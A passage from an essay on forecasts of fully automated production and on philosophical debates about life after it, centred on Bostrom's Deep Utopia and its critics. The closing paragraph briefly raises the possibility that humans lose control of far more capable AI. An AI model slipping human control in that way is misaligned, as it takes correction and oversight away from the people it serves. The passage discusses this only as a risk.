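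The AI Futures Project has made both kinds of mistake. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came less than three months later. The group deserves credit for publishing its errors, but a forecast that can move this much in three months is a poor basis for planning around a particular year.

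The reply to the sceptics is strongest where a lack of intelligence held robots back. If AI removes that obstacle, the past forty years of disappointing robots will be a poor guide to the next ten. But AI does not directly remove other obstacles, such as gearboxes that wear out, grippers that drop things and factories that take years to build. Musk's Optimus robot fell behind schedule during some of the fastest AI progress on record.

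Past errors therefore give little reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier or later, but they do justify adding time to forecasts that depend on large numbers of new machines. The amount is hard to estimate because nobody has yet seen how quickly industry can grow when superintelligent AI manages it.

### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys asked directly about complete automation of production. The AI Impacts question about occupations comes closest. It is stricter because it includes surgeons and salespeople, who could keep their jobs even if machines made every product, but looser because it asks when machines *could be built* for every occupation, which might be long before anyone had built enough of them.

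Question wording has also caused problems for LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the survey had actually asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later reworded its report.

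The people who reply may also differ from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing its survey only vaguely in the invitations and offering $50 to participants, and it found no sign of a large bias. But 85% of those it reached did not answer. Background matters, because respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than the others did.

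The respondents were experts in AI, not manufacturing, which is the most serious limitation for this subject. When AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. Construction, repair and mining were not among the top five. Since then, AI has advanced much faster in computing and mathematics than robots have in repairing machines.

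AI researchers can judge when a program might be able to plan a repair, but they are less likely to know how often a rock crusher breaks down or how a mechanic frees a rusted bolt. Mining engineers, toolmakers and maintenance managers know much more about these things, though they may underestimate how fast AI can improve. A survey could give both groups the same list of jobs, from changing a crusher's bearings to rebuilding a machine tool, and ask when machines could do each one for a year with nobody on site.

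## Philosophical arguments about life after automated production

If machines could make every product and everyone received a fair share, people would still want some things that no factory could supply, and many might wonder what to do all day. Philosophers can help judge whether such a world would be worth having, though they can't say when it will arrive.

### What stays scarce

In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first has to add another 20 metres, and so on. Robot shipyards could make both yachts longer but could never satisfy both owners. The biggest yacht is a positional good, which people value because others do not have it.

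The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term in 1976, used it more broadly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs his definition as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Automation would affect Hirsch's examples in different ways:

- Machines could copy an Old Master perfectly, but the painter can't produce any more originals.
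- A quiet suburb or an undiscovered beach loses its appeal when too many people arrive. Robots could build more suburbs, but cheap travel would bring crowds to the beach sooner.
- A status symbol loses its value once most people own one, so making more of them defeats the purpose.

Making everyone richer doesn't end competition for scarce goods either. Suppose three people want the house with the best view and would pay up to £1 million, £2 million and £3 million for it. At auction, the highest bidder gets it for slightly more than £2 million. If all three become a thousand times richer and raise their limits in proportion, the same person gets it for slightly more than £2 billion.

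Hirsch expected positional goods to make up a growing share of what people want as they become richer, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Bostrom agrees that people have spent most of their gains on consumption, much of it positional. But he doesn't think these wants would keep people in work after full automation, because hardly anyone would pay for their extra hours.

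People would have to compete in other ways. Hirsch thought that much positional competition was wasteful, as when candidates spend extra years in education competing for the same number of top jobs. Bostrom notes that everyone could gain by agreeing to stop some of these contests. The Economist adds that other contests, such as sport, are worth keeping. A society could create more first places by inventing more sports, although winning a sport that few people play would not be worth much.

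### The hand-thrown bowl

Other goods are scarce because people value their history. Suppose a potter makes a bowl for her brother's birthday, and a machine builds a copy that matches it atom for atom. Either bowl will do if the brother just wants a good bowl, but the copy won't do if he wants the one his sister made. A better machine would not help, since she would not have made its copy either.

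Unlike Drexler's coal and diamond, the two bowls have the same arrangement of atoms, but they still differ in the way the brother cares about. Complete automation, taken literally, could therefore never include his sister's bowl. A more useful question is whether machines could make an object with any given set of physical properties. Even if they could, some people would still have a reason to make pots by hand.

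The same applies to some services. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says, for example, that customers or voters might insist on a human priest, prostitute or politician even if a machine could do everything the human does.

Studies of how much people care who made something have had mixed results. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people preferred handmade objects even when machine-made ones worked better. The preference was strongest for objects with symbolic value, such as those people use to express something about themselves.

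Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, found no such preference for computer games. Their 1,025 participants included designers, who told an AI coding agent how to improve a simple game, and buyers, who said what they would pay to play the result. For other games, an AI instructed the coding agent without human help. Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' games when they did not know who had designed each one, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap should have shrunk by much more if buyers had cared about having a human designer.

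This is weak evidence of how a brother feels about a bowl his sister made, because the designers were strangers, the buyers played for about a minute, and an AI wrote the code in every case. It is better evidence about ordinary purchases, where knowing that a stranger helped make a product may add little to its price.

People are also easy to fool about whether art is human-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures. Respondents thought a person had made their favourite picture 77% of the time, while everyone else thought so of the same pictures 55% of the time. Even among those who most disliked AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it. A dishonest dealer could therefore sell AI pictures as human art, and buyers would still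 get the pleasure of believing they owned human art. Buyers who wanted art made by a person would have to trust somebody's word about where it came from.

### From plenty of goods to nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if technology solved all their practical problems. He assumes that AI does what people intend and that governments cope, so he can focus on what happens next. The book takes the form of a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, who tries out many answers without committing to one.

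He distinguishes several kinds of utopia, which Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, summarises. Applied to cycling, they look like this:

1. In a *post-scarcity* world, nearly everyone can have a bicycle.
2. In a *post-work* world, nobody has to build bicycles, or do any other job, for a living.
3. In a *post-instrumental* world, nobody has to make an effort for any practical purpose. People don't need to cycle to keep fit, because technology can do that for them.
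4. In a *plastic* world, people can also reshape their bodies and minds. A cyclist could have a champion's legs, or feel the joy of a mountain descent without leaving the sofa.

The last two depend on technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having nearly all the technological abilities that physics allows. Cuthbertson puts it anywhere from years to millennia away.

Complete automation of production would take people no further than the second kind of world. Robot factories could make exercise bikes, but people would still have to do their own exercise. A post-instrumental world would require machines that work inside the body and brain, where Jones's objections to nanotechnology are strongest. Someone could therefore accept everything Altman says about robots and still doubt that leisure will ever lose its practical purpose.

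Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, writes that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". Bostrom thinks people could deal with it by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools would prepare children for hobbies, conversation, art, sport and spiritual life instead of jobs. *The Economist* mentions aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and pensioners as people who live, or once lived, without ordinary work. These examples make Bostrom's optimism plausible, though aristocrats had servants and many pensioners can look back on a career.

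"Deep redundancy" is the loss of practical reasons to do anything, including hobbies. Bostrom argues that many leisure activities are partly a means to something else, and that advanced technology would provide a shortcut to it. Tiny robots could condition people's muscles while they slept, and a machine could install a new language in the brain without any study.

The shortcut to learning would be extremely difficult to build. Bostrom says in Bi's interview that a machine would have to read millions, billions or even trillions of connections between brain cells and work out what they encode. It would then have to determine how to change them without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character too much, and make the changes. He calls this a task for "mature superintelligence". Until then, people who want to learn something will still have to study, and this could remain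 true long after they lose their jobs to automation.

Bostrom doubts that raising children is safer from automation than other activities, although it looks that way. If an AI could be a better parent in every respect, he writes, you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Even enjoyment is not a secure reason to do things, because someone who gardens only for pleasure could get the same pleasure from a brain implant.

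The argument works for anything people do for a result, if pleasure counts as a result. It doesn't affect someone who values gardening itself. That person would refuse the implant for the same reason the brother would refuse the copied bowl.

### Purposes that might survive

Cuthbertson reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, rich experiences such as contemplating great beauty, activities worth doing for their own sake, artificial purpose, and what he calls sociocultural entanglement. Pleasure and rich experience would not give people anything they needed to do, but they could still make life very good. Bostrom thinks many people dismiss pleasure too quickly, and that it might matter most.

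An artificial purpose is a goal someone adopts to have something to pursue. Bostrom's example in Clearer Thinking is golf. Nobody needs a ball to be in 18 holes, and anyone could put it there by hand, but the golfer's goal includes the rule that only a golf club may move it. In a post-instrumental world, people could set goals that rule out help from AI. Chess players already do this, and The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

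Some people would find such goals too arbitrary. Bostrom answers that other people can provide real ones. If A wants B to have what B wants, and B wants A to do something personally, then A has a purpose that no machine can fulfil. The potter is in this position because her brother wants a bowl she made herself. Traditions work similarly, since a community would not be keeping up its rituals if it sent robots to perform them.

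In Bi's interview, Bostrom makes a related point about parents. If a robot that looked exactly like a child's mother secretly replaced her and did everything slightly better, the child would never know, but would have lost the relationship with her. This qualifies his remark about harming children, because continuing the relationship might justify less skilful parenting.

He also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, and urgent needs such as preventing pain to the sun, which hides the stars during the day. The comparison doesn't show that quiet values exist. People who already have few urgent needs may provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

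Scott Alexander, reviewing the book for Astral Codex Ten, finds some of these purposes gimmicky. If A promised to be sad unless B climbed Everest, B would have a reason to climb it, but A's sadness would exist only to supply that reason. Bostrom concedes that his two-person case is "a bit hokey" but says that subtler versions are common. The bowl example supports his claim, because the brother wanted the bowl for its own sake and not to keep his sister busy.

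Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would lift, the winner would be whoever missed the fewest sessions. If athletes could buy better bodies, the richest would win. Chess has survived the arrival of better machines, but this doesn't meet the objection, because chess players haven't had to face opponents who could buy a better brain. Sports could ban such changes, as they ban doping now, but officials would have to decide which bodies counted as natural.

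Alexander's favorite proposal, which Bostrom mentions only briefly, is to have zones where the machines do not intervene. A climber there could die, and Alexander asks what should happen if one falls into a crevasse and shouts for help. If rescuers come, the risk was never quite real, and if they don't, people will watch someone die whom they could easily save. He suggests that people might need to agree on a safe word in advance, and that arguing over such rules could itself give them something worth doing.

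Even if people had purposes, their lives might not be meaningful. Hammerton explains that, on philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Nobody could meet this condition if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good, and develops his own theory of meaning that allows this to be enough.

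He may have conceded too much to Metz. If the potter is the only one who can give her brother what he wants, her effort isn't redundant and does produce value. Her contribution is smaller than curing a disease, but so are most people's contributions today.

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never works out how to weigh different values against one another. A life might contain far more pleasure and beauty than any life today but somewhat less meaning. To judge whether that is an improvement, people would need to know how much pleasure or beauty makes up for a given loss of meaning. Bostrom has said that he wrote the book to help readers think about these questions for themselves, not to defend a thesis. That is a fair description of the book, but it leaves open whether such a life would be better than ours, which is the question that matters most to anyone deciding whether to pursue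 it.

### Changing the wants instead

Factories help people get what they want, but in a plastic world people could also change what they want. This connects automated production back to transhumanism, because technology that could make moods, skills and bodies to order would allow people to design human beings as well as products. In his summary of the book, Bostrom writes that human nature would become "fully malleable".

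Changing people's desires could solve problems that production can't. If two billionaires each want to own the biggest yacht, no shipyard can satisfy both, but both could be content if one of them had that desire removed.

Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and asks what would give people's lives a shape if those needs disappeared. Transhumanists answer that people would change themselves to live well under the new conditions. They argue that boredom depends on how a brain works as well as on the world around it, and that people could alter their brains and gain abilities that make new pleasures possible. The Economist quotes Bostrom's claim that the range of possible experiences extends far beyond those open to "our present unoptimised brains".

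A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor suggests that the wish for a purpose might fade. The reviewer would expect to feel very differently about needing one over a life of millions of years. Some Eastern cultures already discourage attachment to purpose, which the reviewer considers a stronger argument than most of Bostrom's.

The objection is that this changes people's wants instead of meeting them. The Economist uses the example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who is immortal, controls his own virtual world and is terribly bored. He keeps giving himself new passions, from higher mathematics to writing operas, and eventually prefers to think about table legs. These passions relieve his boredom, but it is hard to say that they make his life better.

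The objection is clearer if the potter dies before she can make the bowl her brother wants. A treatment that removed his desire for it might leave him calmer, but it wouldn't give him the bowl, and he might refuse the treatment out of loyalty to her.

The objection is much weaker when people want to be rid of a desire. A smoker who loses the craving for cigarettes has lost nothing he cares about. But a mother worried about her child wants the child to be safe, not just to stop worrying. Changing a desire is therefore most defensible when the person would choose the change beforehand, understanding well what it involved. The billionaire might gladly give up his rivalry, or he might regard it as the best thing in his life.

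A person's later approval of an edited desire proves very little, because anyone who can edit the desire can also edit the person's opinion of the result. Peer would presumably have approved of any passion he had chosen. Bostrom argues that people who look down on engineered bliss might change their minds if they tried it. Even if they did, that would not show they had been wrong, just as a heroin user's enthusiasm does not show that heroin is good for people.

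One story in *Deep Utopia*, as Alexander retells it, is about a rich man who leaves his fortune for the benefit of his space heater. His trustees can't benefit something that wants nothing, so they add an AI to it, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks what the trustees should have done if the newly intelligent heater had asked to go back to being a heater. It could not have consented to the change beforehand, and asking it afterwards would have meant consulting a mind that the trustees had created.

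Who controls the treatment also matters. A government might find it cheaper to make a million people content with small flats than to build them large ones. Those people would say they were satisfied, so nobody could detect the change by surveying them. If a few people owned the machines, as David Wood fears, the treatment would be an efficient way to keep everyone else from protesting.

Bostrom has long defended enhancement, and in his 2005 paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* he criticised writers who believed that greater human capacities and longer healthy lives would undermine human dignity. But someone can welcome a better memory and a longer life and still object to a change in what they care about.

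The closest Bostrom comes to a reply in *Deep Utopia* is to say that people should look for the best trajectory rather than the best final state. One way to apply this would be to let people change gradually and approve each step before taking it. That would rule out the government's trick with the flats if people really were free to refuse. But many small steps can lead to a place nobody would have chosen at the start. Bostrom recognizes this, and compares imagining a utopia to cosmetic surgery, where removing a wart improves a face but a long series of further improvements may not.

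### Whether Bostrom's people are too human

Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, argues that Bostrom doesn't take his own transhumanism far enough. She calls a future in which humans rule a solved universe with their present biology and desires "a fantasy". In her view, anyone who lived to see such a world would change, and would want to. She argues that most of its inhabitants would probably be new forms of life or conscious machines, but that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare.

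She is right that Bostrom gives most of his attention to human worries about usefulness, boredom and meaning, though her criticism is partly unfair because he also discusses the space heater and enhanced brains. A being that could redesign its own motives might have none of these worries, or might have others that people today can't imagine.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar criticism on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks Bostrom asks how people very much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", would want to live for eons. Other people, now and in the past, have cared more about honour, defeating enemies or having countless descendants, and would find little in the book to help them. Hanson recalls that people in the Soviet Union once assumed that aliens would be communists, because aliens must be very intelligent. He considers it just as unlikely that creatures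 in the far future will share the values of one academic culture in the 2020s.

Hanson is probably right about the range of values. Someone who lived for conquest would be hard to satisfy in Bostrom's peaceful world, except through a game or a change in what they value. But this doesn't show that purpose and meaning concern only modern academics, since religions have dealt with both for thousands of years.

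Bostrom's interview in an August 2024 episode of Clearer Thinking contains a partial answer to both critics. He says that a sensible life in a solved world would be "significantly different from our familiar human existence" and might require people to give up some of their values. He also says he wrote for people in an AI company, a government or some wider body who may one day have to decide what kind of future to aim for, and he wants them to have something to read first. Those people would probably still have ordinary human values, whatever their descendants became. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia* quotes another of his reasons, that an extreme case can reveal what people value now, much as a particle accelerator reveals what matter is made of.

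This is a good reason to begin with human worries, but it makes the decision harder. If the future will belong mostly to beings unlike us, the group would be choosing for them without knowing what they would want. It could try to keep as many options open as possible, but it would still have to make some early decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who may copy themselves.

Hanson also considers it quite unlikely that people would remain rich, at peace and in full control of machines far more capable than themselves. Bostrom deliberately set aside the problems of aligning AI and governing its use in *Deep Utopia*, so he doesn't try to refute this. He does say that most people's effort should go into solving those problems. The group he wrote for may never get to decide anything if humans lose control first.
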